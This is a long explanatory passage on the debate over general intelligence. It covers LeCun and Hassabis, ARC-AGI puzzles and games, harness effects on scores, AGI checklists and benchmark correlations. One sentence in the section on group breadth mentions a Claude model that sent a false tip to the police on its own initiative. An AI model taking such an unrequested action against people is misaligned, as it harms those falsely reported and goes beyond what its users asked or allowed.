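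Goldblum and colleagues use this to prove their own no free lunch theorem. On a large enough set of random labels, no system of limited size, whether a brain, a language model or another machine, can do appreciably better than guessing. For example, LeCun estimates that the brain has room for 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so it can memorise at most that many random yes-or-no labels. Given 10^18 of them, it could memorise about 0.3% and would have to guess the rest.

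The researchers used trained neural networks to compress the labels in real image collections and in tables on various subjects, and usually got them much smaller than random labels could be. They also trained networks designed for images on tables about topics such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, treating each column as a pixel. The design of these networks relies on neighbouring pixels being related, which means nothing in a table, yet they still learned to make good predictions. So a system can be specialised for one kind of problem, as the visual cortex seems to be, and still work well on others.

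One explanation for how a single learner can do well on many different problems is that it prefers simple patterns, which would help if most real problems also have simple patterns. GPT-3 was far more likely to produce simple number sequences than complicated ones, and larger versions had a stronger preference for simple ones. Even language models with random parameters, before any training, had this preference.

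This reply does not answer LeCun's point about blind spots. Researchers collected these data sets because somebody had noticed something worth recording and had a use for the predictions. If the world also contains structure that people never notice, the data sets won't include it. But that matters little for the wider problems people face, since people don't want help with problems they can't notice.

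### General or universal?

Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", The Decoder reports. He accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. He calls a system general if its design could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

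He thinks brains meet this standard because they are approximately Turing machines, and he thinks the large AI models are too. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a few simple rules and unlimited memory, and it can carry out any calculation a computer can.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who published after this exchange, reply that people are neither general nor universal in these senses. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, but argue that even if they were, finite memory, time and attention would limit people to a "tiny sliver" of the possible problems. LeCun had already told Hassabis that a trained person with endless pens and paper could in principle compute anything, but would be hopelessly inefficient at most of it.

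Goldfeder and colleagues have the stronger argument here. An ordinary laptop is approximately a Turing machine, since it can run any program that fits in its memory, but nobody thinks that makes it intelligent. Being able to run a program is also different from being able to learn one. Hassabis's definition is too generous, the opposite fault to LeCun's count, since nearly every computer comes close to meeting it, at least for calculation.

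Hassabis's other reply is stronger. He finds it amazing that people invented chess at all, along with everything else in modern civilisation "from science to 747s", using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is evidence of what people can do with limited memory and time. It also counts against the claim that people adapt well only to tasks that mattered in evolution, since writing is only about 5,000 years old and our ancestors didn't need calculus to survive.

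Calculus probably reuses older abilities, such as a sense of space and quantity. But if the tasks we evolved for include everything we can do with our evolved abilities, the claim that human intelligence is narrow no longer rules much out.

Science is better evidence for Hassabis's view than chess is. People invent games that people can play, but nobody designed atoms to be easy to understand. Physicists have worked out how atoms behave, even though that behaviour is unlike anything in ordinary experience.

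### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to drop AGI as a goal and aim for what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI system could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. It wouldn't need to have these skills at the start. Goldfeder and colleagues measure progress towards SAI by how fast a system learns new skills.

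They expect specialised systems to get there first. A system with limited energy has less to spend on each task as it takes on more of them, and training on several tasks at once can make a model worse at some of them. Their favourite example is AlphaFold, which probably predicts protein structures far better than a system that also had to fold laundry would. They also think specialised systems could help most where human judgement is poor, such as in choices affected by known biases.

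The history of machine learning partly supports the opposite view. Goldblum and colleagues describe how engineers once used separate designs for images, text and other data but have increasingly replaced them with the transformer, the type of network that underlies language models. They also show that a program can test many specialised learners on held-out data and choose the best one with little loss. A system made of specialists can therefore be general from the user's point of view. Goldfeder and colleagues nearly agree, noting that some large models already send each input to specialised parts of the network.

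They also argue that language models are a poor route to SAI because errors build up as the output gets longer. If each word has a probability e of being wrong, and one wrong word ruins the answer, then

probability that an answer of n words is right = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 0.1% per word, an answer of 1,000 words would be right 37% of the time and one of 10,000 words 0.005% of the time. This assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. Models trained to reason often correct their mistakes, and OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts show that a model can produce long, correct arguments.

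SAI is a better goal than AGI in one respect, because it puts learning first. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports LeCun's more recent remark that real intelligence appears when someone solves new problems without prior training.

But the definition has some of the faults that Goldfeder and colleagues find in AGI. "Any task humans can do" is a human benchmark, and exceeding people at all of those tasks would take more breadth and a higher level of performance than many definitions of AGI require. They also say that the extra tasks must have "utility", but don't define the term. Speed of learning is also hard to measure, because a system might need few examples but a lot of computing power, or learn new games quickly and new languages slowly. Someone still has to choose which tasks to test and how to weigh them.

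### How far human skills carry over

Arguments about all possible problems can't show how broad human intelligence is in practice. To find out, we need to train people on one task and test them on another, as researchers do with language models.

Around 1900, many educators believed that subjects such as Latin and geometry strengthened the mind in general. The American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested this idea in 1901. In one experiment, people practised estimating the areas of rectangles until they were much better at it, then estimated the areas of other shapes and sizes. The improvement carried over only in part, and unpredictably. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share specific elements.

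Later research has mostly supported them. The psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined the results of many studies in which children learned chess or music, or practised tasks that train working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. They measured gains in standard deviations, where a gain of 0.34 would move an average child from the 50th percentile to the 63rd.

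Chess lessons appeared to raise scores in school subjects and on cognitive tests by about 0.34 standard deviations, and music lessons by about 0.16. Memory training raised scores on similar memory tasks by 0.46 but on other skills by only 0.12. Even these small gains were probably overestimates, because many studies compared the trained children with children who did nothing new, and the extra attention and excitement could have helped. When the comparison children also took up a new activity, the benefits beyond the practised skill shrank to almost nothing.

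Chess expertise is narrow even within chess. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a board for five seconds and asked them to set it up again from memory. A master remembered far more pieces than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but hardly any more when the pieces stood at random. Years of practice had taught the master the patterns of real games without improving the master's memory in general. A classifier fails in much the same way on inputs unlike its training data.

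On this evidence, people transfer skills between distant fields no better than small language models do, and perhaps worse. The comparison is rough, because the children had already spent years learning many other things when the chess lessons began, while many of the models started with easily corrected weaknesses, such as giving answers in the wrong format. Reasoning training can also make up a much larger share of a model's experience than a few months of chess does of a child's.

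### Abilities that go together

Other research seems to support the idea that humans have a general mental ability. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Researchers have since found the same pattern in hundreds of data sets. People who score above average on vocabulary tests also tend to do so on tests of memory, spatial reasoning and mental speed. A single statistical factor, usually called g, typically accounts for 40–50% of the differences in people's scores across a varied set of tests.

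If two tests have a correlation of 0.5, someone who scores 2 standard deviations above the mean on one (the top 2% or so) will on average score 1 standard deviation above the mean on the other (the top 16%). One score therefore helps predict the other, but many people will do much better or worse than predicted.

These correlations are compatible with the weak results of chess and music lessons, because people could differ in something that helps with many tasks even if practising any one task doesn't improve it. Similarly, a faster processor speeds up every program on a computer, but installing a better chess program doesn't speed up the others.

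The correlations don't prove that there is one general ability either. Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, pointed out in 1916 that they would also appear if each test drew on many separate small abilities and different tests shared some of them. The correlations also reflect only differences between people, on tests that people designed. If everyone were hopeless at some kind of problem, that weakness would not affect the correlations.

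Long and varied training may raise general ability in a way that chess lessons can't. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined studies of more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of schooling raised IQ by about one to five points. This doesn't prove a gain in general ability, because schooling may only improve particular skills that the tests use. But a year at school covers many subjects, so the result fits the idea that variety in training matters for people as well as models.

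### Breadth that belongs to groups

Hassabis cites the 747 as an example of what human intelligence can achieve, but no single person could build one. Building it takes metallurgists, electricians, programmers and accountants, most of whom couldn't do one another's jobs. Much of the apparent generality of human intelligence comes from groups whose members specialise in different things.

Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish what an average educated adult can do from what humanity as a whole can do by training different people for medicine, plumbing or advanced mathematics. An individual has to choose what to learn, because a person who spends ten years becoming a surgeon can't spend the same years becoming a concert pianist. But a young adult could still choose almost any ordinary occupation and learn it well enough to be useful.

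Tools widen the range further. Most people can't multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, but can do it on paper with a method they learned at school. Writing also lets them use what someone else worked out centuries earlier. LeCun's estimate of the brain's storage leaves all of this out.

It therefore makes a big difference whether we compare an AI system with a person or with a society. One language model can answer questions about surgery, plumbing and contract law, so its knowledge is broader than any individual's. But a hospital's staff together know more than any one of its doctors, and they also check one another's work and know whom to ask. The Claude model that sent a false tip to the police had considerable knowledge but no colleague to stop it. A fair comparison would give both sides similar support, by setting a person using a computer against a model using tools, or a company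 against a team of models.

### What follows if people are narrow

If human intelligence is narrow, a machine could match people at everything without being general in any absolute sense. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the criticism that LeCun's complaint is therefore only about terminology. He accepts that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, which is what most people mean by AGI.

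That is mostly fair. Someone who wants help with an illness or a failing business needs a system that can handle human problems, not one that can compute random functions of a million inputs. The human range is the right standard for the wider problems people face, even if it is a small part of what is possible.

People are specialised too, and most are bad at chess, but that doesn't make AI systems any broader or excuse their failures. People and AI may be specialised in different ways. Goldfeder and colleagues picture the tasks that each can do as two overlapping regions. For example, a model can prove new theorems and still lack judgement that almost every adult has.

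The research on people also weakens the case for expecting AI systems that do well on narrow tasks to do well on wider ones. An employer can reasonably hire someone with excellent exam results for a job the exams didn't cover, largely because people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. Researchers found this pattern by comparing people with one another. The same exam score is therefore weaker evidence of a language model's other abilities, at least until researchers have measured how strongly scores on different tasks correlate across models.

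## Measuring how general an AI system is

Researchers don't agree on what to measure when they test how general an AI system is. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) concludes that no empirical test of general intelligence is generally accepted. Proposed tests range from holding a conversation to making coffee in an unfamiliar house. Some researchers measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Others compare its abilities with a list of human ones, or check whether models that do well on one benchmark (a standard set of test problems) also do well on others.

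The best models now learn the rules of small, unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. Measured against a list of human abilities, the models of 2025 were much stronger in some than in others. Scores on different benchmarks rise together, but this doesn't show that improving a model at one task improves it at others.

### A score over every computable environment

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure they called universal intelligence. It covers every environment that a computer could simulate, from a coin-guessing game to a whole economy. In each one, the agent (the system under test) receives observations and rewards, chooses actions, and has to discover the rules for itself. Its score is

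universal intelligence of agent π = sum, over all computable environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect to earn in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Simpler environments therefore count for more. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, compared with about one in a million for a 20-bit program.

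A chess program scores badly because it can earn rewards in hardly any other environment. Under the no free lunch theorem, all learners perform equally well on average when every possible problem counts equally. The weights here are unequal, so the theorem doesn't apply, and a learner that expects simple patterns has an advantage.

Nobody can calculate the score, because finding K(μ) means showing that no shorter program produces the environment. However long we wait, some of the shorter programs may still be running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. The length of any program we find that produces the environment is therefore only an upper limit on K(μ).

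The score also depends on the programming language used to describe the environments. One language might need a single command for an environment that takes thousands of lines in another. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that the choice of language can put even the theoretically ideal agent near the bottom of the scale.

Even an exact score might be of little use for judging how well a system handles the wider problems people face. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, equivalent to about 125 characters of text, has a weight of about 10^−301. Running a shop would take far more bits to describe, so the ability to do it would add almost nothing to a system's score. Later researchers kept the idea of an agent exploring without instructions but chose the environments themselves.

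### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, defined intelligence more practically, as efficiency in acquiring skills. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises Chollet's argument that a benchmark score measures skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data. For Chollet, intelligence depends on how much skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience, especially on tasks unlike any it has seen before.

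He published a set of puzzles to test this, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, such as filling each enclosed space with yellow. The player must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain that every puzzle has a different rule and that solving them takes only concepts most children have by age four, such as objects and counting. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

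For five years AI systems did much worse than that. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger helped little, and scores improved substantially only with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reasoned at length before answering. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. The best entry in that year's competition solved 24% of its private puzzles, and the best in 2026 solved 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

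These scores overstate how well systems learn new rules, because the puzzles are no longer new to the models. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer can have a model write and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the answers with a program and train on the solutions. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, believes something like this has happened, deliberately or not. It tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on puzzles presented as grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those numbers.

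### What a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to do

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. A model is told only that it is playing a game, that it should try to win, and how to send its moves.

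In one game, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover both effects, notice a pattern in the corner of the screen, guess that the aim is to copy it, and plan the turns and dips. In later levels, the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words or numbers, and no conventions such as green for "go".

The designers also checked that each game was new by comparing the length of a single program that plays two games with the combined length of two separate programs. If the single program was less than half as long, the games probably had too much in common. This is a practical use of Kolmogorov complexity, although the check can only compare games the designers know about.

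A player's score depends on the number of actions. For each completed level,

level score = (h / a)²

where h is the human baseline and a is the player's number of actions. Someone who takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and someone who takes ten times as many scores 1%. Players can score slightly more than 100% on a level, but not on a whole game. Later levels count for more, and unfinished ones score zero.

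To set the baseline, the foundation brought 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game once, for up to 30 minutes. The designers kept a game only if at least two players finished it. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, but most people can't solve all of them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. In one game, only two of 14 players finished. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

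### From under 1% to 100%

The scores rose extremely fast:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on private games |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00% |

OpenAI was not alone for long. By mid-November, ARC Prize's *Results* also listed models from Google and Anthropic above 97%.

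ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of games to find out why the two models failed. The models usually noticed what a key did but couldn't use this to work out how the whole game worked. They also mistook new games for old ones, and GPT-5.5 played one as if it were Breakout. Opus 4.7 misunderstood what a click did in another game but still finished the first level in 37 actions, because the level was easy enough for the mistake not to matter. It made the same mistake in the second level and never recovered. This resembles a classifier learning a shortcut feature, since the wrong rule worked until the situation changed.

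Part of the improvement since then comes from a change in how ARC Prize tests models. A harness is the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test. ARC Prize's standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, but kept a record of its recent moves and brief notes. Once the record reached 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. OpenAI compared this with asking the model to figure out the game from scratch each time.

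OpenAI's own products keep the model's reasoning and summarise old material when space runs out. Using both settings raised GPT-5.6's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth. The higher score was fairly close to OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, although the official score at the time made the model seem barely able to play.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% in the standard harness, where the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% in one that kept its reasoning between steps. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other. Even on the setting for no extra reasoning, Astra scored 96.7% when the harness kept its earlier work.

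Comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8% is therefore misleading, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out after making the comparison itself. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain in under two months.

ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, which also treats all developers' models alike. But the human players kept their train of thought between key presses, so the harness that keeps the reasoning seems fairer for comparing models with people. Chollet has accepted general settings available to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, but he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark.

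Tests with purpose-built harnesses show why he sets the limit there. Researchers at Duke University wrote a harness after studying three of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system for the 2026 competition that scored 75.56% with a compressed open model and no internet access. The system tests theories about each game with short bursts of moves and saves the confirmed rules in files. This is impressive engineering, but its designers knew what sort of test the system would face.

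### Did Astra learn faster than people?

When its reasoning was kept, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once the best models understood a game, they generally played it about as efficiently as people. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

Learning uses other resources besides actions. A model can reason at great length before it presses a key without affecting its score. The human players had limited time and earned $5 for each game they finished, so they had good reason to press keys and see what happened. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while the human players were paid roughly $13 per game they tried, before bonuses.

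Chollet's definition also takes account of what the learner already knew. People come to a new game with a lifetime of experience, and Astra's training may have included many games. The action count starts at the first move, so it can't be used to tell whether OpenAI had trained the model on similar games, as the foundation suspects happened with the earlier puzzles. The designers made the private games different from the public ones, which would reduce the benefit of such training but might not remove it.

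Even so, Astra's result is strong evidence that a general-purpose model can learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar world by trying things out. It counts against the view Chollet and colleagues published in January that AI reasoning depends on how well the training data covers the subject.

ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but doesn't call it AGI. It said when it launched the games that a perfect score would not prove a system is AGI. In the games, the same action in the same position always has the same effect, and there is always a definite way to win. Most of the wider problems people face have neither feature. A shopkeeper who cuts prices twice may see sales rise one time and fall the other, and has to decide what counts as success.

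The results also show how little a high score on one test may reveal about a closely related one:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles) | ARC-AGI-3 (games) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 2.55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 72.44% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.5% | 35.00% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 99.95% |

Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, solves as many of the old puzzles as Claude Sonnet 5.5 but scores almost nothing on the games. Its developers may have trained it on similar puzzles, or finding a rule by experiment may be a different skill from finding one in a set of examples. Differences between harnesses could also explain some of the gap. The same people designed both tests to measure the same quality, but nobody could have predicted the game scores from the puzzle scores alone.

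### Checking a model against a list of human abilities

ARC-AGI tests one ability in depth, whereas *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) covers a broad range. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of research on which test scores correlate.

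The method covers ten broad abilities from the theory, each worth up to 10 points, so a total of 100 would mean AGI. Each ability includes narrower ones, which are measured with tasks adapted from tests for people. One task is to use feedback on each attempt to work out an unstated rule for sorting things, and another is to retell a story after a delay. The method specifies tasks that anyone can try on a model, with no fixed set of questions for developers to train on.

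| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 several times since, so these scores are a poor guide to what today's models can do. They are more useful as evidence that progress can be very uneven, since the mathematics score rose six points in two years while the scores for three of the ten abilities did not rise.

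Adding up the points can hide how serious a gap is. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with no lasting memory could still earn nine points for speed, and asks whether anyone could call it generally intelligent. If Hendrycks and colleagues had multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, as one might if every ability were essential, GPT-5's overall score would be zero.

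That would probably be too harsh, because a system can sometimes make up for a missing ability. Reynolds notes that models use very long inputs or search stored text in place of memory. He regards this as faking the ability, but people with poor memories also compensate by keeping notebooks. For someone who wants help running a business, whether the system can recall last month's orders matters more than where it stores them.

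The list also doesn't test how a system copes with the unexpected. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, points out that breadth here means covering many areas and doesn't require the abilities to carry over to new conditions. The list doesn't include acting independently either. GPT-5 scored seven out of ten for on-the-spot reasoning, yet the later GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark launched. The standard harness partly explains the low score, but these results still suggest that a model can do well on short reasoning tasks and badly when it has to work out for itself what the task is.

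Tests designed for people may also measure something different in a machine. Psychologists use short tasks, such as repeating a list of digits backwards, because the results help predict how well people perform elsewhere. To find out whether the results predict anything similar for language models, researchers have to compare many models on many tasks.

### Do scores on different benchmarks rise together?

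The comparison works the same way as Spearman's research on schoolchildren, with models in place of pupils and benchmarks in place of school subjects. Researchers calculate how strongly the scores on each pair of benchmarks correlate. They then look for the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. If that sum accounts for most of the variation, they call it a general factor.

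Suppose there are k benchmarks, and every pair has the same correlation r. The general factor's share of the variation is then

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If every pair of ten tests has a correlation of 0.4, which is typical of tests on people, the first principal component explains 46% of the variance in scores. With a correlation of 0.73, it explains 76%. If the tests were unrelated, it would explain only 10%.

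Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, did the first large analysis of this kind, and others have followed:

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac (2023) | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer (2026) | 19 | 5 | 90% |

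In people, a single general factor usually explains 40–50% of the variation in cognitive test scores. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the share at about half for AI models on a varied set of benchmarks. In a separate comparison of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation was 0.79 within the same category and 0.68 across different categories, so a model's rank in one field is a good guide to its rank in another.

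A model's score on one benchmark therefore predicts its scores on others better than the weak transfer in training experiments might suggest. But the general factor may be weaker than it looks. Ilić and Gignac thought the similarity of their benchmarks had probably raised their figure. They declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence, which they would expect to appear in spatial tests as well as verbal ones. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* similarly concludes from its 75% figure that many popular benchmarks measure much the same thing.

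Release dates have an even larger effect. A model from 2025 beats one from 2020 at almost everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate strongly if the models tested were released years apart, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children of all ages because both increase with age.

Krakauer tried to reduce this effect by comparing only models from the same period. On four benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from the period after reasoning training arrived. This fits the idea that reasoning training improved mathematics more than recall of facts. But four models are far too few to be sure, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

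### Why correlation between models doesn't show transfer

Suppose three companies each train a model in law and mathematics, and training in one subject never helps with the other. The smallest company can afford enough training for its model to score 40% in both subjects, the next 60% and the largest 80%. Law and mathematics scores then correlate perfectly across the three models, and a general factor accounts for all the variation. Yet if the smallest company doubled its mathematics training, its model's law score would stay at 40%.

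Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on every task, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve each one separately because customers want them all.

In the deep world, models that improve at mathematics and coding should also get better at problems they weren't trained to solve, while in the contingent world developers have to work on each improvement separately.

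Epoch AI found limited evidence for the contingent world. After removing the general factor, it looked for the next largest pattern in the scores. Models at one end were good at operating computers and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five most extreme models at that end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five at the other end were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents at the time, and this had not made its models equally strong at mathematics. But the pattern was only on the edge of statistical significance.

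Experiments that change one model's training and measure the effect on other tasks are much better evidence about transfer. The experiments with small models showed that training on mathematics can improve performance on coding or logic puzzles while doing little for medicine, which looks like partial transfer.

Epoch AI also suggests testing models on unusual tasks they can't have practised, to see whether the scores follow the general factor. Such tests are hard to find because nobody outside the AI companies knows what the models have practised. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of games, came close when it launched. Models that led on most other benchmarks scored under 1%, so the general factor was almost no help in predicting which models could learn the games. Half a year later, the leading models could play nearly all of them. The scores alone can't show whether the improvement came from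 better general reasoning, practice on similar games or harnesses that kept the models' reasoning.

### Uneven abilities in the newest models

GPT-6 Astra's score on the games was near-perfect, but its other results vary more. The AGI Society lists 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems that most mathematicians could not solve. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests ordinary computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it works by typing commands.

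To tell from these percentages whether Astra is better at mathematics than at using a computer, we would need to know how people do on each benchmark, because one may be harder than another. But most office workers can do everyday computer tasks and could not begin a FrontierMath problem, so the order of difficulty does seem very different for Astra than for people.

Chollet and colleagues think "jagged intelligence", the usual name for this pattern, is imprecise because it makes the gaps sound random. They say a model does well where its training data covers the subject thoroughly and a program can check its answers, as in mathematics. Astra's success at the games suggests that coverage matters less than they thought, but the games also give clear feedback, since a player knows when a level is complete. People choosing a career or managing a shop seldom get feedback that clear.

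## How well language models choose in controlled experiments

Unclear feedback also makes it hard for an outsider to judge decisions. A good decision can turn out badly, and a choice that suits one person may be wrong for another. Researchers reduce both problems in controlled experiments by asking for many small choices whose possible outcomes they know.

In these experiments, models with reasoning training usually choose more consistently than people and come closer to the highest average payoff. This doesn't always make their decisions better. Some of the newest models ignore circumstances that a sensible adviser would consider, and models released up to late 2025 tended to overestimate what they could do.

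### Judging a choice without knowing the chooser's tastes

How good a decision is depends on the chooser's goals, which an experimenter rarely knows. Spending everything on oranges, for example, may be a good decision for someone who loves them. Economists therefore test whether a set of choices could all serve the same goals, without needing to know what those goals are.

Suppose a shopper has $10 to spend on apples and oranges on each of two days:

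| Day | Price of an apple | Price of an orange | Shopper buys | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 oranges | $8 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 oranges | $8 |

On Monday the shopper could have bought Tuesday's basket and kept $2, so the choice suggests a preference for Monday's basket. Tuesday's choice suggests the opposite preference. If the shopper always likes more fruit, no fixed tastes can explain both choices. Buying four apples and three oranges on Monday, then three apples and four oranges on Tuesday, would have been consistent, because each basket costs $11 at the other day's prices.

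The general rule is called the generalised axiom of revealed preference. If someone's choices show that they like basket A at least as much as basket B, directly or through a chain of other choices, they must never buy B when A costs less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices obey this rule exactly when some well-behaved utility function (a score for how much the chooser likes each basket) could explain them all.

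Afriat's efficiency index measures how badly a set of choices breaks the rule. It ignores a rejected basket unless

cost of the rejected basket < e × amount spent

and the index is the largest e, up to 1, that leaves no contradiction. In the example, the rejected basket cost 80% of the amount spent each time. Any e above 0.8 leaves the contradiction in place, so the index is 0.8. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. In the design used for *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences*, 25,000 simulated people who chose at random averaged 0.60.

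Consistency is a low standard for judging choices. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that a worm about a millimetre long chooses its food as if it were maximising utility. Choices can also be consistent but bad, as when a gambler bets the rent on the same horse every month.

A stricter standard is expected value, the average payoff weighted by probability. A 50% chance of 20 tokens has an expected value of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 tokens. Someone who takes a certain 9 tokens instead may simply dislike risk, so the choice isn't necessarily a mistake. A person's certainty equivalent is the certain amount they value exactly as much as the gamble. The further it falls below 10 tokens, the more they dislike risk.

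Calibration is about a model's beliefs, not its tastes. A well-calibrated model that estimates a 70% chance of success on each of 100 tasks should succeed at about 70.

### An early test of consistency

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same kind of shopping problem. The model divided 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices. The pair of goods was either two risky investments, money now and money in a month, money for itself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers repeated each set of 25 choices 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 Americans. GPT's choices were highly consistent in all four areas, more so than the people's.

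The model's consistency dropped significantly when Chen and colleagues wrote prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", and also when it had to pick from 11 listed options. The first change affects only the wording, so a chooser with stable tastes should have ignored it. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes having coherent preferences from ignoring irrelevant details. Every model tested in that paper preferred more to less, and a model that preferred A to B and B to C usually preferred A to C.

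It isn't obvious whose preferences such tests measure. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the theory assumes a single agent. But a language model can answer as a cautious pensioner in one conversation and a reckless student in the next. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) suggests giving the model one role and testing its consistency within that role.

### Reasoning models and conversational models

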